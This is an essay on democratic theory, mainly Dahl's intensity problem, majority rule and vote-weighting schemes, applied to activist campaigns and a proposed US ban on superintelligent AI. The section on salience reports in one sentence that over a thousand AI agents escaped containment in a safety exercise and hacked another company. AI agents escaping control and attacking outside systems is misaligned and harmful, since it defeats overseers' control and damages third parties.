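# Intense minorities and whether mobilized concern about AI confers a democratic mandate

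## Majority rule, strength of feeling and the campaign to restrict AI

An intense minority is a group smaller than half the public that cares far more about an issue than most people do. Such groups pose an old problem for democratic theory. Under majority rule, a voter who would give up a year's pay to stop a policy counts the same as a neighbor who barely supports it. Theorists disagree about whether this is a defect of majority rule or its purpose. The problem now arises in the politics of artificial intelligence, where a small number of committed people want legislatures to pause or ban the most advanced systems. Some of them also say that most of the public already agrees.

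Majority rule does not account for how strongly voters feel. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 voters, a company wants to build a data center, and 550 residents favor it because the new tax revenue would save each of them about $20 a year. The other 450 live close enough to hear the cooling fans and would each pay $500 a year to keep it away. The majority stands to gain $11,000 a year in all and the minority to lose $225,000, yet the majority wins the referendum by 100 votes. Counting strength of feeling would reverse the result, but it would also give everyone a reason to exaggerate, and measuring it in dollars would favor richer voters. The political scientist Robert Dahl gave this problem its modern form in 1956, and nobody has found a rule that solves it.

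### Preference, intensity, salience and faction

A person's preference is the outcome he or she would choose. Intensity is how strongly the person prefers that outcome to the alternative. Salience is how prominent an issue is in someone's mind when judging politics or voting, and it can be low even when the preference is intense. Someone may dread superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes people at most intellectual work, and still vote on the price of groceries because no candidate ever brings up AI. In the summer of 2026, more than a thousand of OpenAI's AI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the firm Hugging Face, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) recounts. News of that kind can make AI more salient without changing what anyone wants done about it.

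In Federalist No. 10, a newspaper essay of November 1787 in favor of the proposed US Constitution, James Madison defined a faction as a number of citizens "united and actuated by some common impulse of passion, or of interest" that runs against the rights of other citizens or the lasting good of the community. A majority can be a faction too. Calling a group of protesters or a business lobby a faction in Madison's sense means accusing it of wanting something that would injure other people, not just of being noisy. The label is hard to apply in the dispute over AI, because people would first have to decide how dangerous the technology is. Campaigners for a ban believe that they are protecting everyone's life, while an engineer who could go to prison for work that is legal today may see an attack on his rights.

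Madison wanted to contain factions rather than abolish them, since abolishing them would mean abolishing liberty or giving everyone the same opinions. He worried more about majority factions, and his remedy for them was a large republic, with so many competing interests that no one of them could easily take over. A minority faction could obstruct the government and disturb the peace, he thought, but the majority would defeat it by regular vote. This assumes that the majority notices the issue and turns up to vote, an assumption he did not examine at length. Where most citizens pay little attention, a small group whose members write letters, give money and vote on that issue alone may get its way without facing such a vote.

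### Voice, influence and mandate

Getting one's way is different from being entitled to it, and people who argue about activists often run several claims together.

Everyone has the right to speak, assemble and petition their government, regardless of how many people join them or whether they are correct. Officials owe them a chance to make their case, and arguably some attention to it, but not agreement.

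A group has influence when officials act differently because of what the group did. If a senator drops a bill because of a week of angry telephone calls, the callers had influence, however few they were, but this does not settle whether the senator should have listened to them.

A mandate is authority from the electorate to carry out a particular policy. It requires that voters were presented with the policy and chose it, or chose candidates because of it. Legislatures routinely act without mandates. Members of Congress have a general authority to legislate, and a duly enacted ban on superintelligence would bind everyone even if no voter had thought about it. A mandate adds a reason for opponents to give way, since the people have already decided, which is why politicians like to claim one.

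Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, came close to doing so in early December 2026, in a Senate speech asking Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. According to *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026), he called voters' approval of measures restricting data centers in the November midterm elections "an unmistakable message". Some of those voters surely also want the pause and the ban, but others may have objected to noise or electricity bills, and the measures were about data centers.

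Sanders also argues that nobody voted for superintelligence either. In his office's press release of September 3, 2026, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, he said that the public, and not a handful of technology magnates, must determine the future of humanity. That is a good answer to any company that claims popular consent for its plans, but it does not create a mandate for a ban. In a free country a firm may do what the law leaves open without asking the voters, while a legislature needs authority to forbid something. This difference matters less if building the technology endangers people who never accepted the risk, so the question of a mandate depends partly on how dangerous the technology is.

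### What the rest of the public thinks

How close a mobilized minority comes to a mandate depends largely on everyone else, and there are three situations to keep apart.

In one kind of case, most people want a policy, but a smaller group opposes it and wins by fighting harder. Strength of feeling then conflicts with majority rule, and the group needs a justification that does not rest on numbers. Perhaps the policy violates its members' rights, or perhaps they would bear nearly all of the burden. If most people were content with rapid AI development, a pause won by a few thousand determined protesters would be a case of this kind. Another would be companies defeating popular safety rules that they would have to pay for.

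A minority can also be the active part of a passive majority. Theorists speak of a latent majority, one that holds a view, or would hold it, but has not organized or voted on it. PauseAI US, an activist group, sees itself as acting for such a majority. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes its organizing director, Felix de Simone, as saying that a pause was "broadly popular with the US public", and reports his view that the group's job was to turn that popularity into action. If he is right, the activists are not overriding the majority. But the majority may want something milder than the activists do, or may stop agreeing once it hears the drawbacks.

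Finally, the public may have no settled view. This is common with technical policy. People answer a pollster's question that they had never considered, and next month they answer it differently. There is then no majority will for a minority to defy or carry out, and the campaigners and their opponents are both trying to create an opinion. Officials who act in the meantime have to rely on their own judgment and defend it at the next election.

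One campaign can be in several of these positions at once, because public opinion varies with the wording of the policy. Most people may well agree that nobody should build a machine that humans cannot control. Far fewer probably have a considered opinion about how much computation should require a federal license. A movement could therefore speak for a latent majority on the principle even if the public is undecided on nearly every clause of the bill.

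### Who is asking for restrictions

PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023 and has branches in several countries, wants a moratorium on the most advanced systems. It forbids its members to break the law. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that about 1,000 people came to its rally on November 21, 2026. That is a big crowd for this movement. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, once explained the small size of its protests by saying that people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting", as quoted in Transformer.

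StopAI, a San Francisco Bay Area group, calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence and has used civil disobedience, including blockades at OpenAI's offices. Stop the AI Race, which is separate from StopAI, held a rally in September 2026 outside Dreamforce, a large software conference in San Francisco. Torrez (2026) counted about two dozen people there, as reported in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*.

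These numbers are tiny for people who think the world may end, but turnout, whether high or low, is a poor gauge of intensity. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a gap between the urgency that AI safety advocates express and their openness to drastic measures. The gap could mean that they do not quite believe what they say, but temperament and respect for the law also keep people at home. Someone who expects a catastrophe and dislikes crowds may feel as strongly as the man who fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices.

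ControlAI, a nonprofit based in London, works on legislators more than on the street. It asks governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014, has no mass membership and is best known for open letters. In March 2023 it asked AI developers for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. By October 2025 it was calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely and the public strongly supports developing it. The second condition matters to the question of mandates because it puts the burden of winning public consent on the people who want to build superintelligence.

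In March 2026 the institute organized *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose endorsers include ControlAI and PauseAI as well as the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. More than a million people had signed it by September. If all of them were American adults, they would be roughly one adult in 250, and signing takes a minute. The text also covers much besides superintelligence, including concentrated corporate power and companies' legal liability, so it is unclear from the total which part moved people to sign.

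The activists' accounts of themselves need to be read with some care. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) compiled a guide to the grassroots groups in November and warned that the organizations had written most of the entries and that nobody had independently checked their claims.

Other groups have recently joined the core groups in protesting. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* called for a walkout on October 20, 2026, with partners such as National Nurses United, the climate activists of the Sunrise Movement and the Women's March. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported that the protesters wanted a freeze on rapid AI development and more thoughtful regulation from Congress. On December 5, hundreds more marched through London with Pull The Plug UK and the climate group Extinction Rebellion, partly to oppose data center expansion. A wider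 coalition draws bigger crowds but makes a vaguer demand, because a nurse who fears automated care and a climate campaigner who objects to data centers can march together without wanting the same law.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The strongest demand now before Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which targets the technology itself. Sanders introduced it on September 23, 2026, with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Six months earlier, Sanders had introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the Senate. That bill would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passed safeguards.

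The Sanders bill combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on advanced AI. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill defines superintelligence as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower threshold, covering systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks. The pause would apply to systems whose training takes 10²⁵ or more computing operations. It would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has issued clear rules. From then on, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a federal charter. Developers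 would also have to submit their plans before starting work and get approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

The bill's most contested provision would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six "precursor characteristics", traits that could lead to superintelligence. They include deceiving humans and the capacity to automate AI research or greatly speed it up. The critic Del Schlangen, writing in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), points out that the sponsors said when they announced the bill that today's models can automate such research. By their own description, then, the bill would outlaw systems that the leading laboratories are developing now.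 Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI, which is true but does not answer the objection. A voter who tells a pollster that superintelligence should be illegal is probably picturing a future machine, so the answer can hardly be read as consent to withdrawing a product already in use.

People who worry about AI are divided over the bill. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reported that several employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, had endorsed it, but that it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but withheld its endorsement and asked for a more measured approach. In November Casar himself floated a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would deal only with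 recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. He thought it might attract some Republicans.

Many AI companies and investors oppose restrictions on this scale, although the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have called for more government oversight. Some of the industry's money goes to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. A rival network, Public First, supports candidates who favor regulation.

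## Whether a few who care greatly should prevail over many who care little

Dahl examined this question in the fourth chapter of *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956). Madison had wanted a constitution that would keep majorities from violating other people's rights. Dahl restated this worry in terms of feeling, suggesting that a modern Madison might want the constitution to stop a rather apathetic majority from forcing its policy on a minority that cares intensely. Dahl saw the appeal of this aim but did not think any constitution could achieve it.

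### Dahl's distributions of preference

Dahl arranged citizens in a line, from those who strongly favor a policy, through the lukewarm, to those who strongly favor the alternative, and asked what shapes the distribution could take. The table below does something similar for 100 imaginary voters and a proposed restriction on AI.

| Distribution | Strongly for | Mildly for | Mildly against | Strongly against |
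| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broad agreement | 70 | 20 | 8 | 2 |
| Mild division | 5 | 43 | 47 | 5 |
| Two hostile camps | 45 | 4 | 4 | 47 |
| Intense minority, mild majority | 43 | 2 | 50 | 5 |

Majority rule has no trouble with broad agreement, since numbers and strength of feeling favor the same policy. A mild division is also tolerable, as when the restriction fails by 52 to 48 but few of the losers mind very much. According to Wikisum's *Dahl*, a set of old graduate-student notes on the book, Dahl thought democracy could cope with distributions that have a single peak, because most citizens can accept the result. Two hostile camps of similar size are far more dangerous, and Dahl had the American Civil War in mind. Strength of feeling cannot settle such a conflict, because both sides feel strongly.

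The intense minority in the last row is the hard case. The restriction fails by 55 to 45, although nearly everyone who supports it cares greatly and nearly everyone who opposes it could accept it. Democratic theorists therefore have to choose between numbers and intensity or find a rate at which to trade one for the other.

It is also hard to tell who cares greatly, because nobody can observe another person's feelings. Dahl admitted he was unsure what could justify judging one person's preference stronger than another's. He therefore distinguished the feeling from its outward signs and worked with the signs, meaning what people say and do about an issue. Someone who gives up weekends and savings to stop a data center presumably cares more than a neighbor who does nothing about it.

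Morgan (1957), in *A Postscript to Professor Dahl's “Preface”*, called Dahl's perplexity "peculiar". In a note on another point, Morgan remarked that when his head aches, no evidence will convince him otherwise. That is true, but a legislature would have to compare how strongly different people feel, and it can observe only outward signs. Some of those signs, such as attendance at hearings, also depend on people's schedules, so a retired lawyer can attend every hearing while a nurse who works nights attends none.

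### Why Dahl doubted constitutional remedies

Even if officials could recognize an intense minority, they would need a rule that helps it without helping every minority that merely wants its own way. Admirers of the US Constitution often point to the Senate, where each state has two seats regardless of population, and to judicial review, the courts' power to strike down laws. According to Wikisum's notes, Dahl thought neither solved the problem.

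Equal representation of the states helps people who live in small states, whether they care or not. It does nothing for people who care intensely but live in California or are scattered across the country. Judges protect the interests they find in the constitution, whether the people who hold those interests care about them a lot or hardly at all.

Another drawback of a supermajority requirement is that it helps only minorities that want to block something. The 45 supporters of the AI restriction want a new law. They are 6 votes short of the 51 they need under simple majority rule, and they would be 22 short if new laws required two thirds of the vote.

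Dahl concluded that "no solution to the intensity problem is possible through constitutional or procedural rules". A veto for minorities is also most useful to minorities that are already powerful. Democracy Paradox's *Thoughts on Robert Dahl’s Polyarchy* (2021) reports that Dahl believed true majorities protect marginalized groups better than institutions designed to shield minorities, and adds that the Supreme Court, the Senate and federalism have all been used to oppress African Americans.

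Dahl believed that broad agreement on basic values among citizens and politicians protects minorities. This agreement rules out the worst policies before any vote takes place and leaves only fairly narrow disputes. He thought the constitution had lasted because American society was democratic, rather than the reverse. This may be right as history, but it gives little guidance on a new issue where nobody yet knows how far the agreement extends.

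### Government by minorities

Dahl did not believe that majorities govern in practice. He set out eight conditions for a full democracy, which he thought no country had met or was likely to meet, and called systems that meet them to a relatively high degree polyarchies. *Polyarchy & Participation* (Krouse, 1982) traces how the theory developed. According to Dahl, elections and constant political competition increase the size, number and variety of the minorities that leaders must take into account, but do not produce majority rule. He distinguished polyarchy, which he called "government by minorities", from dictatorship, which is government by a single minority. Organized groups bargain with one another and with officials, and most of the public takes little notice.

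In such a system, Dahl wrote, an "active and legitimate group" will very probably make itself heard effectively at some stage. He thought this "no mean thing", but a group can be heard and still lose, and even a group that wins has only won a negotiation. *Robert Dahl, A Preface to Democratic Theory* describes polyarchy as a way to ensure that nobody has unchecked power, rather than a way for "the people" to decide outcomes. Dahl also knew how hard it is to extract a mandate from an election, and he gave organized groups no basis for claiming to speak for the electorate.

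Hill argues in *Response to Kirby Goidel, Nicholas T. Davis, and Keith Gaddie’s Review* that even politicians elected by majorities will sometimes cater to intense minorities.

### Kendall and Carey's reply

Two couples, the Joneses and the Smiths, are having coffee after dinner. They could play bridge, go to the movies, listen to chamber music on the radio, or sit and chat. Three of them have only mild preferences, but Mr. Smith cares enormously. He is tired and had chamber music playing all afternoon as he worked, so he wants only to sit and chat.

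Kendall and Carey (1968) open *The "Intensity" Problem and Democratic Theory* with this scene. They reject the idea that intense preferences should win just because they are intense, and they find the question harder than some theorists do. Those theorists, they write, think Mr. Smith should have his way because that is both fairer and less likely to cause a quarrel.

Dahl had written of majority rule that "probably no one would advocate the Rule for every situation", and that some people might find it intolerable when a bare majority that hardly cares defeats a large minority that cares very much. Kendall and Carey also objected that he gave no ethical justification for making an exception and appealed to the value of stability instead. They were equally critical of the political theorist Henry Mayo, who accepted that the lukewarm majority should win and defended this only by saying that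 the situation would seldom arise.

The complaint about Dahl is justified, because fairness and stability can require different things. Two minorities may care equally about an issue, but one will riot if it loses while the other will obey the law. The threat of a riot is a reason to appease the first minority for the sake of stability, but not for the sake of fairness.

Kendall and Carey's own account depends on people anticipating each other's reactions. Mr. Smith's friends at the dinner table can see that he is tired and can guess what sort of evening they will have if they drag him to the movies, without having to measure his feelings. He can guess how often they will put up with him. According to Kendall and Carey, a good political system gives strangers the means to make "correct reciprocal anticipations" of this kind. A majority that ignores how the losers will react may lose the cooperation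 it needs to carry out its policy.

Kendall and Carey thought elections are bad at measuring how strongly people feel, because ordinary voters cannot express even their own real preferences through them, let alone foresee how their decision will affect other people's willingness to cooperate. They also distrusted polls that ask people whether they agree strongly or mildly. Representatives are better placed because they meet. Kendall and Carey cite the conservative writer James Burnham, who defended the time that members of Congress spend chatting with constituents, lunching with experts from the bureaucracy and drinking with lobbyists, because that is how members learn what different groups need and what they will not accept. Supporters and opponents of a change then plead their cases before what Kendall and Carey call a "jury" of those whom the issue does not affect.

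Congress could handle an AI bill in this way. The sponsors would find out whether developers would comply with a licensing rule, move abroad or fight it in court for years. The developers would find out whether refusing mild rules would make harsh ones more likely. Each side would only have to predict what the other would do, so neither would need a common unit for measuring how strongly people feel.

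However, a process that depends on predicted reactions gives more weight to groups whose reactions matter. A company can threaten to move its laboratory, while a worried retiree has almost nothing to withhold. Shapiro (2017), in *Collusion in Restraint of Democracy*, argues that people with intense preferences and abundant resources easily hijack institutions meant to encourage deliberation and use them to bargain for what they want. Liberty Fund's *Madison's Theory of the Republic* is much more sympathetic to Madison, but it too says that elected officials seem unable to resist or temper the demands of significant groups.

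Even more troubling, Kendall and Carey gave the American system an "A+" for its performance before the Civil War, because Senator John C. Calhoun of South Carolina and others had clearly warned Congress that the agitation over slavery would end in disunion. The warnings were accurate, but they came from the slaveholders' side. Enslaved people had far more to gain or lose than anyone in the Senate, yet they had no representatives there whose reactions others had to anticipate. Even perfect understanding among represented groups therefore doesn't ensure that the people with the most at stake are included.

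### Fifty-five against forty-five

The hypothetical vote on a data center measured strength of feeling in dollars. Suppose instead that an AI restriction would make 55 voters worse off by 1 unit of well-being each and 45 voters better off by 3 units each. The majority says no, by 55 to 45. The sum of gains and losses is

45 × 3 − 55 × 1 = 135 − 55 = 80,

so on balance the group would be better off with the restriction. The supporters do not even need to gain 3 units each. Anything above 55/45, or about 1.22, would make the total positive. *Voting Squared* has a similar example, in which a bare majority that does not feel strongly blocks a park that would greatly benefit a large minority of elderly people and families with young children.

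The total means something only if a unit is worth the same to everyone, and that cannot be inferred from people's choices. If every number on one voter's scale were multiplied by ten, the voter would still make the same choices. If a unit on the opponents' scale is worth 2.5 units on the supporters' scale, the opponents' losses come to 137.5 and the restriction does more harm than good. People often make rough comparisons, and nobody seriously doubts that losing a job is worse than waiting a few months for a better chatbot. But a factor of 2.5 is much harder to rule out when the effects are mixed and uncertain.

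Exaggeration is another difficulty. If the outcome depends on how strongly voters say they feel, a supporter who feels 3 has reason to report 30, and an opponent who feels 1 has reason to exaggerate too. Capping reports at 10 does not help much, because everyone who wants to win will report 10. The totals are then 450 for and 550 against, the same result as under majority rule. Morgan observed that the economist Kenneth Arrow's theory of social choice had to assume that people represent their choices honestly even when it hurts them, and called that assumption false. Quadratic voting is one attempt to discourage exaggeration, by making each additional vote on an issue cost more than the last.

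Honest reports can mislead too, because people who have long had to make do with little may stop wanting more. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey mention women who expressly support decisions that confirm their own subordination, and admit that they find such cases particularly difficult. Of the 55 opponents of the AI restriction, 30 might never have been able to afford a good doctor. Cheap medical advice from AI would help them a great deal, but they do not expect it and report a loss of only 1. If their true loss is 4, the opponents lose 30 × 4 + 25 × 1 = 145 units, which is more than the 135 that the supporters gain. The same can happen on the other side, among workers who assume nobody will ever protect them from automation.

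These problems show that a group cannot establish that it should win just by saying how strongly it feels. Intensity is still relevant, since a friend who ignored Mr. Smith's exhaustion would be a bad friend.

### May's theorem

The best-known formal argument for majority rule comes from the mathematician Kenneth May. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, considered a group that has to choose between two alternatives, x and y. A voter who prefers x enters 1, a voter who prefers y enters −1, and an indifferent voter enters 0. A voting rule turns the list of entries into a decision for x, a decision for y or a tie. May proved that simple majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions:

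- Decisiveness: the rule gives exactly one result for every possible list of entries.
- Equality: the result stays the same if voters trade entries, so it makes no difference who cast which vote.
- Neutrality: if every voter reverses his or her entry, the result reverses as well.
- Positive responsiveness: if x is tied or winning and one voter moves toward x, then x wins.

For each condition, Hansen (2009) gives an example in *Kenneth O. May* of a rule that violates it. Adopting both alternatives when the votes are equal violates decisiveness. Counting one person's vote twice violates equality. Requiring a two-thirds majority for x violates neutrality, and declaring a tie unless everyone agrees violates positive responsiveness.

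The proof starts from equality, which means that only the numbers of 1s, 0s and −1s can matter. Suppose that equally many voters favor x and y and that the rule picks x. If everyone switches sides, neutrality requires the rule to pick y. But the numbers on each side are the same as before, so the rule must also pick x, which is impossible. Equal numbers must therefore produce a tie. Positive responsiveness then means that one more vote for x breaks the tie in favor of x, and that x still wins with any further votes. The same reasoning applies to y.

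None of May's four conditions mentions intensity. Decisiveness comes closest to excluding it, because it requires a single result for every list of 1s, 0s and −1s, and these lists are the rule's only input. Under May's ballot format, a supporter who would gain 3 units and one who would gain a hundredth of a unit both enter 1, so the difference is lost before the rule is applied.

If voters could enter any number, the rule "add up the entries and follow the sign of the total" would also meet all four conditions. The result doesn't depend on who entered which number, it reverses when all the signs reverse, and a small increase in anyone's entry breaks a tie. The WordDisk encyclopedia article *May's Theorem* notes that many rules satisfy the conditions once voters can rate the alternatives. The theorem is therefore not an argument against counting intensity. It does imply that when ballots record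 only which side people are on, the 45 can beat the 55 only under a rule that favors certain voters, favors one outcome, or responds the wrong way to additional support.

Some theorists also deny that majority rule is the best expression of political equality. Hyland (1995), in *Democratic Theory*, argues that equality requires a proportional distribution of power. Abizadeh, in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, points to persistent minorities, whose members have equal votes but face an inequality that a majoritarian view cannot explain. That argument is strongest for groups that lose on nearly every issue. People who care about one new issue, as many AI campaigners do, may lose on it but still be in the majority on taxes, schools and health care.

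### Power in proportion to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey would replace equal power with this principle: "Power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes." They define a person's stake as the difference a decision makes to his or her interests, understood broadly as human flourishing rather than money. Strong feeling alone does not count, so a man who is furious about the color of his neighbor's curtains has no claim to a vote on them.

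Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that familiar institutions already match power to stakes to some extent. Towns decide local matters because their residents have the most at stake. Individual rights leave people in charge of decisions that mainly affect themselves, such as what to believe. National elections give everyone an equal vote because people have roughly equal stakes in the country's general direction. Where stakes are plainly unequal, they think equal power shows less respect for people, because it leaves those with much to lose at the mercy of those with little.

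They also prove a result about voting. Let Iᵢ(x) measure how well option x serves person i's interests, and let f be a function that can give extra weight to gains for people who are badly off. In a vote between x and y, person i's vote has the weight

|f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y))|.

If everyone votes for the option that better serves their own interests, the option with the larger sum of f(Iᵢ) always wins, because the weights on the winning side add up to the total gain from choosing that option and the weights on the losing side add up to the total loss. In the example of 55 against 45, if all units of well-being count equally, the supporters have a total weight of 135 and the opponents 55, so the restriction passes. If f is the square root, a supporter whose well-being rises from 1 to 4 gets a weight of 1, while one whose well-being rises from 100 to 103 gets about 0.15.

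Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that people would still need to vote even if the stakes were already known, because officials may know roughly how much a decision matters to people without knowing which option they prefer. Setting the weights beforehand also removes the temptation to exaggerate on the ballot, although people would then have reason to exaggerate to whoever sets the weights. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, agree that votes may have unequal weights but argue that Brighouse and Fleurbaey's way of weighting them faces serious objections. They prefer a different criterion, which they think fits better with the value of personal autonomy.

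AI risk poses a special difficulty, because the size of the stakes is itself what people disagree about. Suppose that the 45 supporters expect to gain 3 units each because they believe that unrestricted AI could kill everyone, and that the 55 opponents expect to lose 1 unit each because they think the danger is imaginary. If the supporters are right, the restriction protects the opponents too, and all 100 people gain 3. If the opponents are right, all 100 lose 1. The total is either 300 or −100, and it cannot be 80, a figure that counts the danger as real for some voters and imaginary for others. If p is the probability that the danger is real, each person's expected gain is

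3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1,

which is positive when p is greater than one quarter. The voters' real disagreement is about p, and adding up their feelings does not settle it.

A catastrophe that kills everyone gives everyone a very large and roughly equal stake. Under the proportionality principle, they should therefore have equal votes, and the restriction fails by 55 to 45. Even if campaigners are right about extinction, they have no greater stake than the people who ignore them, so they get no extra power. Greater expertise would not earn them extra votes either. Brighouse and Fleurbaey want experts to have influence by persuading others, and they would have the whole electorate represent the interests of future generations.

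Some stakes in AI policy differ from person to person. An engineer may lose a career, an illustrator may keep one, and a patient may wait longer for a drug. But anyone weighting votes by these effects would first have to decide how fast AI will improve, how many jobs it will replace and how dangerous it is. Brighouse and Fleurbaey see nothing objectionable in people voting on the basis of conflicting beliefs, provided the beliefs are all reasonably informed. That is sensible when people are deciding how to vote, but it does not settle how much weight an official should give each vote.

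### The charge of elitism

All these proposals assume that a quiet majority cares little. Walker (1966) challenged that assumption in *A Critique of the Elitist Theory of Democracy*. He was criticizing political scientists, including Dahl, who described democracy as competition between leaders for the support of a mostly passive public. Walker thought they had turned a radical ideal into a conservative one. He argued that earlier democrats had valued participation because it educates citizens and widens their sympathies, while the newer theorists valued stability and thought apathy helped the system run smoothly.

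Walker's main example was the political apathy of many Black Americans. He wrote that taking it as a sign of satisfaction overlooked the violent repression that had long kept them out of ordinary politics. People may also stay quiet because they feel inadequate, because no organization supports them, or because the parties offer them no real choice. This is a serious objection to any theory that infers how strongly people care from how they behave. In Dahl's hard case, the majority seems to care little, but some of its members may care a great deal and have learned that saying so is useless.

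Walker also thought his colleagues had neglected social movements. They tended to see movements as threats to democracy, whereas he saw them as a way to force onto the political agenda new issues that cautious politicians would rather avoid. He doubted that competition among leaders could by itself explain laws such as the Civil Rights Act of 1964. He did not claim that movements are always benign, and his examples included the Ku Klux Klan.

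Dahl (1966) replied in the same issue of the *American Political Science Review* with *Further Reflections on "The Elitist Theory of Democracy"*. He objected to the label "elitist" as a polemical epithet and denied that the dozen or so writers Walker had grouped together shared a doctrine. His central complaint was that Walker had mistaken their description of widespread political inactivity for approval of it. Dahl called American rates of participation "deplorably low" and wanted them to be much higher, especially among the groups that took part least. But he warned that more participation is not always an improvement, since turnout had risen rapidly in the last years of Germany's Weimar Republic, before the Nazis took power.

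Dahl agreed that movements deserved study but asked for sharper hypotheses than Walker's. Walker had speculated that high rates of crime or suicide might go with low rates of voting. Dahl had a colleague check the figures on suicide, and American states with higher suicide rates tended to have higher turnout in presidential elections, with a correlation of 0.24.

In 1982, Krouse reviewed the exchange and largely sided with the critics. In the *Preface*, Dahl had described American politics with obvious approval and suggested that a large rise in political activity might bring in people with authoritarian leanings and weaken the agreement on which polyarchy depends. Krouse concluded that Dahl's account of how democracies work had become his account of how they ought to work. Dahl's later writings gave much more weight to participation, and Krouse thought this broke more sharply with the earlier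 theory than Dahl was willing to admit.

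## Voting rules that count strength of preference

Economists have proposed several voting rules that openly take strength of feeling into account. Under most of them, a voter who wants more influence over one decision has to give up influence over others, which gives people less reason to exaggerate how strongly they feel.

### Vote trading

Legislators already give something up to gain influence when they trade votes. Suppose that three legislators, Adams, Baker and Clark, face two bills. The first would make Adams 5 units better off and each of the others 2 units worse off. The second would make Baker 5 units better off and each of the others 2 units worse off. Without a trade, both bills fail by two to one. If Adams and Baker agree to support each other's bills, both pass. Adams and Baker then gain 3 units each, Clark loses 4, and the three together gain 2.

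If Clark instead loses 4 units from each bill, Adams and Baker have just as much reason to trade, because they still gain 3 each and the bargain doesn't require them to consider Clark. But Clark now loses 8, which leaves the group worse off by 2.

In 1962, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock were among the scholars who thought a market in votes would make decisions reflect preferences more accurately. Casella and Sanchez, in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, review what became of this idea and call it misleading. Besides the harm to people in Clark's position, they point out that a vote is worth something only if it can change the result. Once someone controls 51 votes out of 100, the other 49 are worthless. According to research they cite, a competitive market in votes would leave people in a large electorate worse off overall than ordinary majority rule.

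### Cumulative and storable votes

Cumulative voting gives each person several votes, which they can spread across candidates or issues or put on just one. Storable votes, developed by the economist Alessandra Casella, apply the same idea to a set of yes-or-no decisions. In a simple version, everyone casts one regular vote on each proposal and gets one bonus vote to use on any one of them.

If all 45 supporters of the AI restriction from the earlier example use their bonus votes on it, they cast 90 votes. The 55 opponents, who care less, may use theirs on schools or taxes instead, in which case the restriction passes 90 to 55. But if 36 of them use their bonus votes against it, it fails 91 to 90. Either way, the supporters have no bonus votes left for anything else.

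Casella and Sanchez give a formula for how much the bonus vote should help. Let K be the number of proposals, θ the weight of the bonus vote compared with a regular one, m the average intensity of a voter's preferences, and M the average intensity on whichever proposal a voter cares about most. Relative to deciding everything by coin toss, the expected gain under storable votes divided by the expected gain under majority rule is

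(Km + θM) / (m(K + θ)).

The ratio is above 1 because M is larger than m. In an example with four proposals, where a bonus vote counts the same as a regular vote and intensities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, m is 0.5 and M is 0.8. The ratio is then 1.12, so the bonus vote adds 12 percent to the gain. The formula assumes that neither side tends to feel more strongly than the other and that nobody can tell in advance which side will be larger.

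People seem able to use such a system. *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey) found that laboratory subjects cast more votes on decisions they cared more about. They did not follow the theoretically best strategy, but the results were nearly as good as if they had. *Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections* (Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2008) estimated the effect of a bonus vote in student elections. When the minority felt especially strongly, it had a 15 to 30 percent chance of winning at least one contest, and 85 to 95 percent of those victories raised total welfare.

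However, a bonus vote measures strength of preference only roughly, because a voter who cares slightly more about AI than about schools uses it the same way as one who cares only about AI. Giving each voter more bonus votes does not help much, because in a large electorate the best strategy is to put them all on one proposal.

### Quadratic voting

Under quadratic voting, a person who casts v votes on a proposal, for or against, pays v² credits.

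| Votes on one proposal | Total cost in credits | Cost of the last vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 |
| 4 | 16 | 7 |
| 10 | 100 | 19 |

Suppose that winning rather than losing is worth g credits to a voter, and that each vote she buys raises her side's chance of winning by p. If she buys v votes, her expected benefit minus her cost is

pgv − v².

One more vote brings her a benefit of pg and costs her about 2v, the derivative of v². She should keep buying until the two are equal, which happens at

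v = pg/2.

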